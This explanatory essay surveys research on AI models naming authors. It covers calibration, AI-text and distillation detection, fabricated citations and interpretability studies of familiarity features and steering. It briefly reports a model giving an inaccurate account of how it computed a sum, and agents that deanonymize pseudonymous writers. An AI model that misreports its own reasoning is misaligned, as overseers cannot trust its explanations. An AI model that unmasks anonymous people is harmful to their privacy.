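A false attribution does less harm if it is expressed with low confidence. Desai and colleagues compared the models' stated confidence with their accuracy on the new public texts.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Correct overall | Correct when confidence is 25% or more | Share of answers at 25% confidence or more | Wrong at 80% confidence or more, share of all answers |
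|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% | 86.6% | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 14.9% | 16.9% | 76.2% | 18.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% | 52.2% | 16.0% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3% | 14.8% | 52.6% | 26.7% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.8% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 72.0% | 5.1% |

Fable 5.2 is badly calibrated, since its answers with a stated confidence of 25% or more are right 87% of the time. It named Caspar Kaiser with only 27% confidence. But its stated confidence still helps separate right answers from wrong ones. The table implies that only about 7% of its answers below 25% confidence were right. For every 100 texts, a user who accepts only names given with at least 25% confidence gets about 22 correct names and 3 wrong ones, while a user who accepts every name gets 27 correct names and as many as 73 wrong ones.

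The cutoff has to suit the model. At the same 25% confidence, an answer from GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 4 Argon is right only slightly more than half the time, and one from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is almost no evidence of who wrote the text. DeepSeek named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence about 17 times as often as Fable 5.2 did. The cutoff also depends on the texts. If a librarian asked mostly about obscure essayists, fewer of Fable 5.2's confident answers would probably be right, because it would recognize fewer of the authors.

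Fable 5.2 attributed 1,240 Reddit comments five times each, and its overall accuracy barely changed from run to run. It gave the same name in all five runs for 404 comments, and 310 (77%) of those names were correct. When its answer changed between runs, it usually moved from one wrong name to another. Disagreement between runs is therefore a good reason to doubt an attribution, but a model can also repeat the same mistake in every run, as Fable 5.2 did for the other 94 of the 404 comments.

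### When the author is an AI

AI writes at least part of a growing share of new texts, so naming only a human author for them would be at least partly wrong. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The literary magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for relying on the answer. The author was later cleared of misconduct. Desai and colleagues argue that relying on a model's answer would have been reasonable only a few months later. In their test of 860 documents, Opus 4.7, the newest Opus model for most of May, correctly judged whether AI had written the prose 84% of the time, and Fable 5.2 did so 92% of the time.

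False accusations against human writers have become very rare on the benchmarks. Gemini 4 Carbon labelled only one of 9,687 human-written English documents as AI-generated, and it detected 97% of the fully AI-generated ones. Newer writing may be harder to classify. Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram considered human, though some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written. Mixed authorship causes more trouble, because the benchmarks count a human text as AI prose even if a model has only lightly polished it.

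Identifying which AI wrote a text is an authorship question with a few dozen possible answers. Researchers had 34 models from 11 companies write a total of 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and asked five models who wrote each one.

| Model giving the answer | Right company, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Right company, texts from the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
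| Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

Many attributions were false despite the near-perfect scores. When Fable 5.2 answered "Anthropic", it was right only 51% of the time, because it also credited Anthropic with many texts from smaller companies. The same evidence from a text can make an answer more or less reliable, depending on how common each source is. Such answers would presumably be more reliable for ordinary web text, where the three large companies' models account for more of the writing than in this collection. Identifying the exact version of a recent model from its writing is still almost impossible. Fable 5.2 did so for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same company.

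Fable 5.2 recognized 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 77% of those by its successor, Kimi K2.6. It recognized none of the texts by the next release, Kimi K3, and credited nearly all of them to Claude. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon did the same.

One explanation is distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's output and the new model picks up some of the other's style. US agencies have reported that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has reported that Moonshot extracted output from Claude between May and July 2026, and Kimi K3 came out that July. The alternative explanation is that a model guesses a well-known name when it doesn't recognize the writer, as ChatGPT and Gemini seem to have done with Piper's drafts. Kimi K3 may have been too new for the other models to recognize.

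The fallback explanation fits most of the open-weight models whose texts were credited to Claude, because the explanations given for those answers mention few of the traits that distinguish Claude's writing. But the explanations for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, mention several of these traits, including dry wit, far more often than those for the same companies' earlier models. Generated explanations are weak evidence, so Desai and colleagues also compared the models' writing using a standard stylometric measure, based on 150 common words and 16 features such as punctuation and sentence length. The more a model's writing resembled Claude's rather than GPT's on this measure, the more often the detectors answered "Claude" (correlation 0.85).

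Recent models from several companies share a dense style, which might have created a false resemblance. After the team adjusted for that, Kimi K3 was still closest to a Claude model, though its shift towards Claude was only about half as large as before. The resemblance therefore seems real, but a measure of style can't show what caused it. The claim of distillation rests mainly on the reports, one of them from a competitor. If the reports are right, the answer "Claude" misstates who wrote the text but partly identifies where its style came from.

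A model can also falsely attribute its own imitations to real people. Opus 5.5 wrote comments in the style of 565 Reddit users, given only each username and forum, and then had to say who wrote them. For 166 of the users, it both rated the name as familiar and could identify their real comments. It attributed at least one of its own imitations to 74 of these 166. Anyone who relied on the model to authenticate a comment could therefore be misled, though the test doesn't show whether the imitations would fool a human reader.

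### Less anonymity, and more wrong suspects

Piper expects that within a year or two, a company will be able to paste a former employee's anonymous review into a chatbot and learn who wrote it. The ICML results suggest that something close to this is already possible for people who write a great deal in public. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* describes a stronger method, in which AI agents use web search and databases to link pseudonymous profiles to real people within minutes. Someone with no public writing under their own name is much harder to identify from text alone, but a search may still find them through the facts they mention.

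Writers have few good defences. Deleting old posts doesn't remove what existing models have learned from them. Rewriting a text with AI protects well-known authors least. Of 34 stories whose authors Opus 5.5 rated very familiar, it attributed 32 correctly before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. Developers could make their models decline to name authors more often, but that would also stop the librarian from finding out that Harrow wrote "Two Clocks".

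The errors create a different danger for people who are not anonymous. If the former employee has never published anything, the chatbot may name a colleague who has, just as Opus 4.7 named Piper as the author of a friend's messages. Because the two share interests and vocabulary, the colleague is a plausible author, and the employer has little reason to doubt the answer.

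## Tests with titles, names and references

A title contains almost no prose, so tests with titles reveal little about style. These tests do help explain why a model fails to produce a name that has long been public.

### From obscure papers to famous ones

Zhong and colleagues began with ten million records from an index of scientific literature and kept the 1.92 million that passed their checks. They sampled 9,108 papers from these, in eight fields and all published by 2019, and sorted them into 13 bands by citation count, from 0 to 2 citations up to more than 4,096. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each received a paper's title and year and had to list its authors without searching.

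The main score is the error rate introduced earlier:

Error rate = (H + U) ÷ (M + H + U)

M is the number of authors the model named correctly, H is the number of wrong names it gave, and U is the number of true authors it left out. Suppose a paper has one author and the model names that author and two other people. M is 1, H is 2 and U is 0, so the error rate is 2/3 even though the answer includes the paper's only author.

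All three models had error rates above 0.98 on papers with 0 to 2 citations. The rate fell as citations rose, reaching 0.36 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the most cited papers. Most of the improvement came at the highest citation counts. GPT-4o's error rate was still above 0.92 for papers with 129 to 256 citations, and only 1.5% of the 1.92 million papers have more citations than that, so its answers would be of little use for nearly all of the collection.

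The team used citation counts to estimate how common a paper is in the models' training data, which outsiders can't search. To check that this was reasonable, they searched an open collection of training text for a sample of titles, each together with its first author. The average number of hits rose with citations, from 0.02 in the lowest band to 661 in the highest. The hit counts are rough, since capitalizing every word of the title cut the average in the highest band to 18.

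Each doubling of a paper's citations reduced the odds of error by about a third. The team adjusted for field, year, title length and number of authors, but not for how famous the authors are. Well-known researchers write many of the most cited papers, so a model that guesses the best-known name in a subfield will be right about those papers more often. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more accurate guessing rather than better memory of who wrote each paper.

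The test's main limit is that the models had no way to abstain. Their instructions were to give names and nothing else, so a model that didn't know the names could only make them up. An assistant that can say "I don't know" would presumably give fewer false names, though it would be no better at naming the true authors.

### Extra co-authors

The models added people to short author lists. For single-author papers, they gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong. For papers with 11 or more authors, they gave 10.0 names, of which 7.0 were wrong. The average for single-author papers was 3.1 names in medicine, where large teams are normal, and 2.1 in mathematics, where they aren't. The models seem to have learned how long an author list usually is in each field, and they give about that many names whether or not they can recall the real ones.

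Names later in the author list were less reliable. Among GPT-4o's answers that included at least one true author, 41.7% missed the first author and 70.5% missed the tenth. One likely reason is that bibliographies often shorten a list to the first author and "et al.", so the first name appears in training data more often than the others.

The wrong names resemble those of real researchers. Chinese names made up 16.2% of the author names in the collection and 17.3% of the wrong names the models gave. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) uses the term "author bricolage" for a similar pattern in invented references, in which models recombine plausible surnames from a field into teams that never wrote a paper together. Readers who know the field may find such a list more convincing than other readers would, because they recognize the surnames.

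### Recognition without recall

A model that fails to name a paper's authors may never have stored them, or it may have stored them and failed to recall them. Zhong and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by giving GPT-4o the same 9,108 papers as multiple-choice questions. Each question offered the true author list and three false lists of the same length, made up of random names from the same field. They corrected the scores for guessing:

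Corrected recognition = (accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

Random guessing scores 0% and perfect choices score 100%. The team also made two harder versions, in which each false list was the true list with one author replaced. In one, the replacement was somebody from the same field. In the other, it was someone who had written other papers with the first author. The table compares corrected recognition with recall, which is one minus the error rate.

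| Citations | Recall | Random teams | One name swapped | One collaborator swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.9% | 78.9% | 78.2% | 52.8% |
| 33–64 | 3.8% | 94.5% | 90.3% | 74.3% |
| 257–512 | 13.2% | 98.5% | 95.2% | 82.3% |
| Over 4,096 | 64.5% | 100.0% | 93.4% | 94.5% |

To recall an author, a model has to come up with a name and judge that it fits. When it is given a list of options, it only has to judge. Because GPT-4o recognizes authors much more often than it recalls them, Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the failures happen in coming up with the name, and that the model has stored far more about who wrote what than its answers show. Even on papers where its error rate was above 0.5, it chose the correct author list over the random teams 93.9% of the time.

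But GPT-4o could have chosen many of those lists without storing the byline. Real co-authors share a country or specialty more often than randomly selected physicists do. A list of four Japanese surnames would stand out beside three lists of mixed origin, particularly if the title mentioned a Japanese laboratory.

Swapping a single name removes that clue but can introduce another. Suppose the true authors are Adams, Brown and Clark, and the false lists are Xu, Brown and Clark; Adams, Young and Clark; and Adams, Brown and Zimmer. Every name on the true list also appears on another list, whereas each false list has a name found nowhere else, so anyone could spot the true list without reading the title. This works whenever the swaps fall in different places, which is probably common because the papers average 3.7 authors.

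The collaborator version is the hardest, and recognition of the least cited papers drops to 52.8%. The overlap between lists can still reveal the answer when a paper has three or more authors. GPT-4o might also know which collaborator works on the subject in the title without remembering the byline. Showing the four lists without the title would be a simple control, since any score above chance would have to come from the lists themselves. Zhong and colleagues did not run this control, so 52.8% probably overestimates how many of these bylines GPT-4o has stored, by an unknown amount.

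Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give better evidence, in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, that models store facts they can't recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to where the fact appears and had it supply the missing detail, by continuing the text or answering a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure, but without reasoning they could not reliably answer plain questions about 25–33% of them. Frontier models had stored nearly as many rare facts as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. When allowed to reason first, the models recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

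Models may not have stored the author names for the least cited papers. Developers train heavily on Wikipedia, but a paper with two citations is much more obscure than most of what Wikipedia covers. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers, and its error rate on the least cited papers was still above 0.98. Reasoning should have recovered some of those names if they had merely been hard to recall. Failed recall is a good explanation for errors on papers with a few dozen to a few hundred citations, where GPT-4o's recognition is high even in the hardest version of the test.

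### Familiarity before the first name

Outsiders can't inspect GPT-4o's internal activity, so Zhong and colleagues put the same questions to two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They recorded each model's activity at the last token of the question, before it generated any names, and fitted a linear formula to predict the logarithm of the paper's citation count from that activity. The formula explained 62% of the variation for Qwen and 59% for Mistral, whereas one based on the title's text explained only 13%. The models' activity therefore reflects how well known a paper is, not just its topic.

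This signal also correlates with errors. Qwen's error rate was 0.994 for the tenth of papers that its activity marked as least known and 0.843 for the tenth marked as best known.

The researchers then altered the activity directly, a technique called steering. They calculated the average difference between a model's activity on papers it attributed correctly and on papers it got wrong. While each model answered questions about 50 papers that it normally attributed correctly, they pushed its activity towards the pattern for wrong answers. Qwen's error rate rose from 10% to 70% and Mistral's from 36% to 82%. (Mistral's starting rate seems oddly high for papers it was supposed to get right.)

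Much of the damage may come from pushing the model in any direction. Pushes of the same strength in random directions raised Qwen's error rate to between 30% and 48%, and Mistral's to about 50%. The chosen direction did more damage than any random one, so it probably matters for recall. But pushing the opposite way did not help the models name authors they had missed. One might have expected it to recover some names if the models had stored them and missed them only because the sense of familiarity was weak.

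### Invented works and real works with the wrong authors

When a user asks for references, the model chooses the papers. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that don't exist from references that get a real paper's authors, title, year or other details wrong.

Early studies focused on invented papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) traces the research back to Walters and Wilder (2023), who had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Many of the invented references combined real researchers' names with titles that nobody had published.

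In a Deakin University study from November 2025, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews about three psychiatric disorders. Mallett (2025), in the news report *Study*, says that 35 of the 176 references were invented. Of the 141 real ones, 64 contained errors such as a wrong date, page number or digital identifier, and 77 were entirely correct. Mallett gives no separate figure for wrong authors. According to Naser, GPT-4o invented 6% of the references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar disorders, which suggests that prevalence matters here too.

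Some references classed as invented are real papers that the search missed. Naser collected 69,557 references from ten models and searched for them in three databases. Under a strict matching rule, the share classed as hallucinated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But a web search found that 71 of a sample of 75 rejected near-matches were real. Counting near-matches as real papers lowered Haiku's rate to 22.8% and left no model above 24%. Author names counted for a fifth of the matching score, so the strict rule could class a real paper with the wrong authors as an invention. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects a similar overestimate in its own first version, which had reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced.

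The most informative recent measurement is in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, by Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. Any real paper counted, even if it wasn't the one removed. They searched four indexes for every title the models gave and checked possible matches by hand.

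Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% cited an invented paper. Another 30.9% named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, and 12.0% named a real paper without a working identifier. In the remaining 1.7%, the model declined to answer. Among the responses with a working identifier, 97.1% gave the right journal and 95.8% gave the right year, but only 51.7% gave the right author list. Models typically gave the right first author and invented the others. Similarly, in the test with titles, GPT-4o made more errors on names later in the list.

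| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Author list right for those papers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |

Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 were equally good at citing a real paper, but Opus was nearly three times as likely to name the paper's authors correctly. Recalling that a paper exists and recalling who wrote it seem to be largely separate abilities. The marking may exaggerate the difference, which could partly reflect how many names each model wrote out. One wrong co-author made the whole list count as wrong, while giving the first author and "et al." earned full credit.

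Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer in 52.1% of its responses and had the lowest rate of invention, at 10.2% of all responses. When it did answer, however, it invented 21.3% of the papers, compared with 13.0% for Sonnet 4.5, an older model that declined less than 3% of the time. Declining more often therefore prevented many false references but did not make Opus 4.8's remaining answers more reliable than Sonnet 4.5's.

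Newer models do better on average. The five models released in 2026 got every detail right in 31.8% of their responses, compared with 14.9% for all 26 models, but they still invented papers in 35.3%. The newest model came out in May 2026, so these figures may not hold for later ones.

The models appear to have made up new false references rather than copied ones already in print. For 50 of the passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was itself a fabrication that the journal had missed. If the models had learned these published fabrications, they should have repeated some of them in the same context. They almost never did, and only 0.1% of their responses shared an identifier with the removed reference.

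### Which judge wrote the opinion

An older test, with far fewer possible answers, used court opinions. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, gave four models the names and citations of American federal cases and asked who wrote each opinion. They used 5,000 cases from each of three levels of court. The table shows the share of wrong answers when the prompt included no examples.

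| Court | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 79.9% | 79.6% | 81.6% | 88.4% |
| Courts of appeals | 95.4% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| District courts | 92.2% | 91.1% | 98.8% | 98.7% |

The models had very probably trained on many of these opinions, since American case law is in the public domain and developers are known to use it. Yet GPT-4 named the wrong Supreme Court justice four times out of five, even though few people have ever sat on that court. These models are long out of date, and the sample was spread evenly over more than two centuries, so it included many forgotten cases. Across all the questions about Supreme Court cases, most models made far fewer errors on the most prominent tenth of cases.

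Each model's wrong answers were concentrated on a few justices, whom it named far too often. Llama 2 favored Joseph Story, an influential early justice, as one would expect of a model that guesses famous people. PaLM 2 favored John McLean, who is better known for his dissents than for his majority opinions, so fame doesn't explain that choice very well.

Dahl and colleagues also asked models about a judge's dissent in a real case where that judge had not dissented. For Supreme Court cases, GPT-4 accepted the false premise 69.1% of the time and PaLM 2 did so 99.0% of the time. Llama 2 never did, but often because it wrongly claimed that the case or the justice didn't exist. A user can therefore cause a false attribution by putting the wrong name in the question.

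### Asking again in a new session

A user who suspects that a reference is false can ask the model several times who wrote it. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) borrowed this idea from detectives, who question witnesses separately and compare their stories. They asked a model who wrote a given title in three separate sessions, then had the same model estimate how much the lists of names overlapped. For "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", the first list had Mark Braverman and three others, another had Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai, and another had Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff.

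Asking a model in several separate sessions who wrote a paper can help show whether it has stored the answer. If it has stored the title with its authors, it gives most of the probability to those names and is likely to produce them each time. If it hasn't, the probability is spread over many plausible researchers, and the names may differ between sessions. The sessions have to be separate because the model's first answer would otherwise be part of the input for its second.

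To test the check, Agrawal and colleagues had each of six models produce 1,000 titles on computer science topics. A web search for the exact wording suggested that GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles and ChatGPT 59.6%. Asking for the authors scored 0.88 at separating GPT-4's real titles from its invented ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking GPT-4 directly whether the paper existed worked about equally well, scoring 0.89 with the best wording. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking for the authors worked better than any direct question. A model can answer "yes" every time it is asked whether a plausible title exists, but it is harder for it to repeat an invented list of authors by chance. Combining both kinds of question worked best for every model.

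The check fails when one guess is much more likely than the others. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three sessions, credited it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The invented title made that pair so probable that GPT-4 named them every time, as it might for a book whose authors it could recall. The check can also mistake a real paper for an invented one, because a model that can't recall the byline may give different authors each time. This would probably happen with most papers that have only a few citations.

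Repeating a request can help identify real references, but it isn't fully reliable. Naser tested this by repeatedly asking models for references, rather than asking who wrote a given one. Of the references that the same model gave in at least two of three runs, 88.9% were confirmed in databases, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. The rate also rose with agreement between models, from 16.5% for titles cited by only one model to 95.6% for those cited by three or more.

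Repeating the question worked much less well for identifying judges. Dahl and colleagues drew ten further answers to each question and treated agreement with the model's main answer as a measure of confidence. When the question was who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, GPT-4's confidence and accuracy differed by 44 percentage points on average, because it kept giving the same wrong justices. There are few justices to choose from and some are very prominent, so a wrong guess can easily recur.

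If the model names a different author for "Two Clocks" in each of five sessions, the librarian can conclude that it does not reliably recall who wrote the text, but if it names Martin Dell all five times, the answer may still be wrong. Checking a catalog would be easier and more reliable. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who only wants to catch false references would do better to consult a publication index.

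## Evidence from inside the model

Two chatbots might both credit "Two Clocks" to Martin Dell, one because it learned the pairing from the quotations site and the other because it guessed. The computations behind the two answers should differ, and researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the difference.

### Reading activity and altering it

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. These numbers are the model's activity, which changes with every prompt while the weights stay fixed. After the last layer, the numbers at the final token determine the probability of each possible next token.

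The simplest way to read this activity is with a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples. Researchers might record a model's activity on questions about famous and invented writers, then check whether a probe can sort new questions into the two groups. Zhong and colleagues used a similar method to find hidden signs of how widely cited a paper is. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits activity into thousands of recurring patterns called features. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

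A successful probe shows that the activity contains some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering, which means strengthening or suppressing a pattern to see whether the answer changes. If strengthening an "unfamiliar name" pattern makes the model decline to answer, and random changes don't, the pattern can cause refusals. It may still have little effect in ordinary use, because the changes made in steering are often much stronger than anything the model produces by itself.

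### A paper that Karpathy didn't write

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024. They built an approximate copy of it with 30 million features, many of which people can interpret. They traced which features in the copy led to each answer, then tested the result by altering those features in the original model.

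The first example used Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, the model continued with "pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the reply was an apology that no record of him could be found. The trace of the chat answer showed that features related to sports made naming a sport more likely, but a group of "can't answer" features had a stronger effect in favor of the apology. Features active in almost any chat activate the "can't answer" group, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group further.

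The model does answer when the question is about Michael Jordan. Features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes responded with words like "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

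The researchers then asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. But when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-authored the study, the model responded that it couldn't confidently name one.

The known-answer features were inactive for Batson, and switching them on made the model invent an answer. Several of them were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to answer. In this case, recognizing the person's name helped suppress the "can't answer" features but didn't supply anything he had written. A famous paper on deep learning was a sensible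 guess once the model was going to answer.

It's less certain that the model had no real paper by Karpathy stored. Lindsey and colleagues infer this from the model's wrong answer, but Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall facts they have stored. The experiment shows why the model didn't decline to answer, but it doesn't show why the model failed to find a correct title.

Some other interventions didn't work as expected. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Most interesting effects required raising activity far above normal levels. The method gave the team satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes.

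### Does a familiar name mean known facts?

Similar features exist in other models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) studied Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names, and another almost only on unknown ones. The second was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called *20 Angry Men*.

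The team then asked the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it refuse to answer nearly every time. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer, while strengthening the known-name feature reduced them only slightly. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

These features affect recall as well as caution. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens, and some carry facts about a person from the name to the place where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name. If authorship works the same way, a model that barely recognizes Ines Harrow's name might have trouble recalling her essays even if it has stored their titles.

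Ferrando and colleagues could not test whether familiarity with a name can exist without facts about its bearer, because they defined known names as those with such facts attached. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured the two separately in four Polish language models. The models answered one-sentence questions about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A probe separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.99 (0.5 is chance) even in the smallest model. Brzezinka graded the answers only for athletes.

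| Model size (billions of weights) | Famous athletes described correctly, strict marking | Lenient marking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The strict marking was harsh, since all five answers about an athlete had to be correct and a length limit cut some of them off. But the smallest model did badly even under lenient marking. Small models usually identified the person correctly but then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. So a model can recognize a name and still get facts about the person wrong. The study didn't check whether the models could name the famous writers' books, though similar errors seem likely there.

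However, familiarity can't always be what switches caution off, because these models declined to answer only twice in 2,520 responses, even though a third of the questions were about athletes who don't exist. Their internal activity distinguished real names from invented ones, but this difference hardly ever led to a refusal. Post-training presumably has to create that connection.

In Gemma-4-12B, an internal signal of how familiar a name is affects whether the model refuses to answer. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka altered a single direction in the model's activity. Pushing it towards unfamiliarity raised refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100%. Pushing it towards familiarity cut refusals on unknown names from 73% to zero, but gave the model no new facts about those people.

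A model can also associate a familiar name with a false fact. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that Gemma, when working in Arabic, confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that altering its entity features affects this wrong answer too. The mechanism seems to respond to whether the model has an answer, regardless of whether it is true. It therefore probably wouldn't flag the error in a model that has learned to credit Voltaire with Evelyn Beatrice Hall's sentence.

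Even when a model does register that it can't answer, the signal may be too weak. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights just before they began to answer. They calculated:

Margin = score of the likeliest token that starts an answer − score of the likeliest token that starts a refusal

A positive margin means the model will probably answer. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but still positive for 27% of them. The parts of the model that push towards answering tended to act in earlier layers than the parts that push towards declining, which often failed to reverse the decision.

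Amplifying the late parts of the models up to three times cut answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20% but raised refusals of answerable ones from 32% to 42%, so it is not a good fix. A small classifier that read the same parts cut those needless refusals to 13% and chose correctly between answering and declining 12 percentage points more often than the models did by default.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, declining is the default and recognition overrides it. The difference could come from the models or from the questions. Nguyen and colleagues studied questions with no available answer, such as those missing a document needed to answer them. They did not study wrong answers to questions that have an answer, and "Who wrote this?" nearly always has one.

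### Detecting invented names and citations

A model's internal activity can also reveal errors while it is writing. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors that score each token as it appears. To get training labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web to check the names, dates and citations in long answers from several models.

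For Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe scored 0.87 at separating invented items from real ones. A version that also slightly adjusted the model's weights scored 0.90, while a method based on how much repeated answers disagree scored 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the real items, the better probe caught 72% of the invented ones. In an answer with 90 real references and 10 invented ones, it would flag about seven invented references and nine real ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false.

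The labels were also unreliable. In a test with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. When the team used the detectors to stop an answer and replace it with "I don't know", meaningfully reducing false answers also removed about half of the correct ones.

Such a detector isn't well suited to catching misattributions. Karpathy and the ImageNet paper are both real, and only the link between them is false. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their approach isn't designed for errors like this. Still, the better detector scored 0.98 on short trivia questions, where a wrong answer usually names a real person or place. It may therefore do better on a one-name reply to "Who wrote this?" than on a wrong credit in a long essay, but the study didn't test authorship of passages.

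A detector that reads one model's activity also works on text written by another model, scoring only about 0.02 to 0.04 lower. It must therefore be responding partly to how plausible the text is, so a high reading isn't simply a measure of the writing model's own uncertainty.

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked at each part of a reference separately. Nine open-weight models generated 108,000 references on computer science topics, and all nine got the authors wrong more often than any other part. When asked for 15 references at a time, Qwen2.5-32B got 40% of the titles right but only 13% of the author lists.

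In the same model, a probe could distinguish correct author lists from wrong ones with a score of up to 0.94. But a probe trained on one part of a reference was close to useless on the others, scoring between 0.46 and 0.59. The model doesn't seem to have a single signal that a reference is false. This fits the finding by Topaz and colleagues that models can often name a real paper but get its authors wrong.

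Chen and colleagues also found 78 neurons, individual units in the network, whose activity correlated with author errors. Suppressing them raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%, and amplifying them fourfold lowered it to 8.5%. Suppressing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 15.3%. The improvement is weak evidence that these neurons specifically cause author errors, because each test covered only about 100 references, and *amplifying* a different set of neurons, linked to errors in papers' digital identifiers, also raised author accuracy to 23.7%.

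### What a stated reason is worth

A librarian who can't inspect a chatbot's internal activity can still ask it to explain its answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanations with the computation they had traced. When asked for 36 + 59, the model correctly answered 95. It had estimated the sum at roughly 92 and, in parallel, used a stored rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, it instead described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

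The method the model described is a correct way to add, but the trace showed it using a different one. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, which is a different process from learning to add. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of book reviews can write a good paragraph about an author's style whether or not it used style to choose the name.

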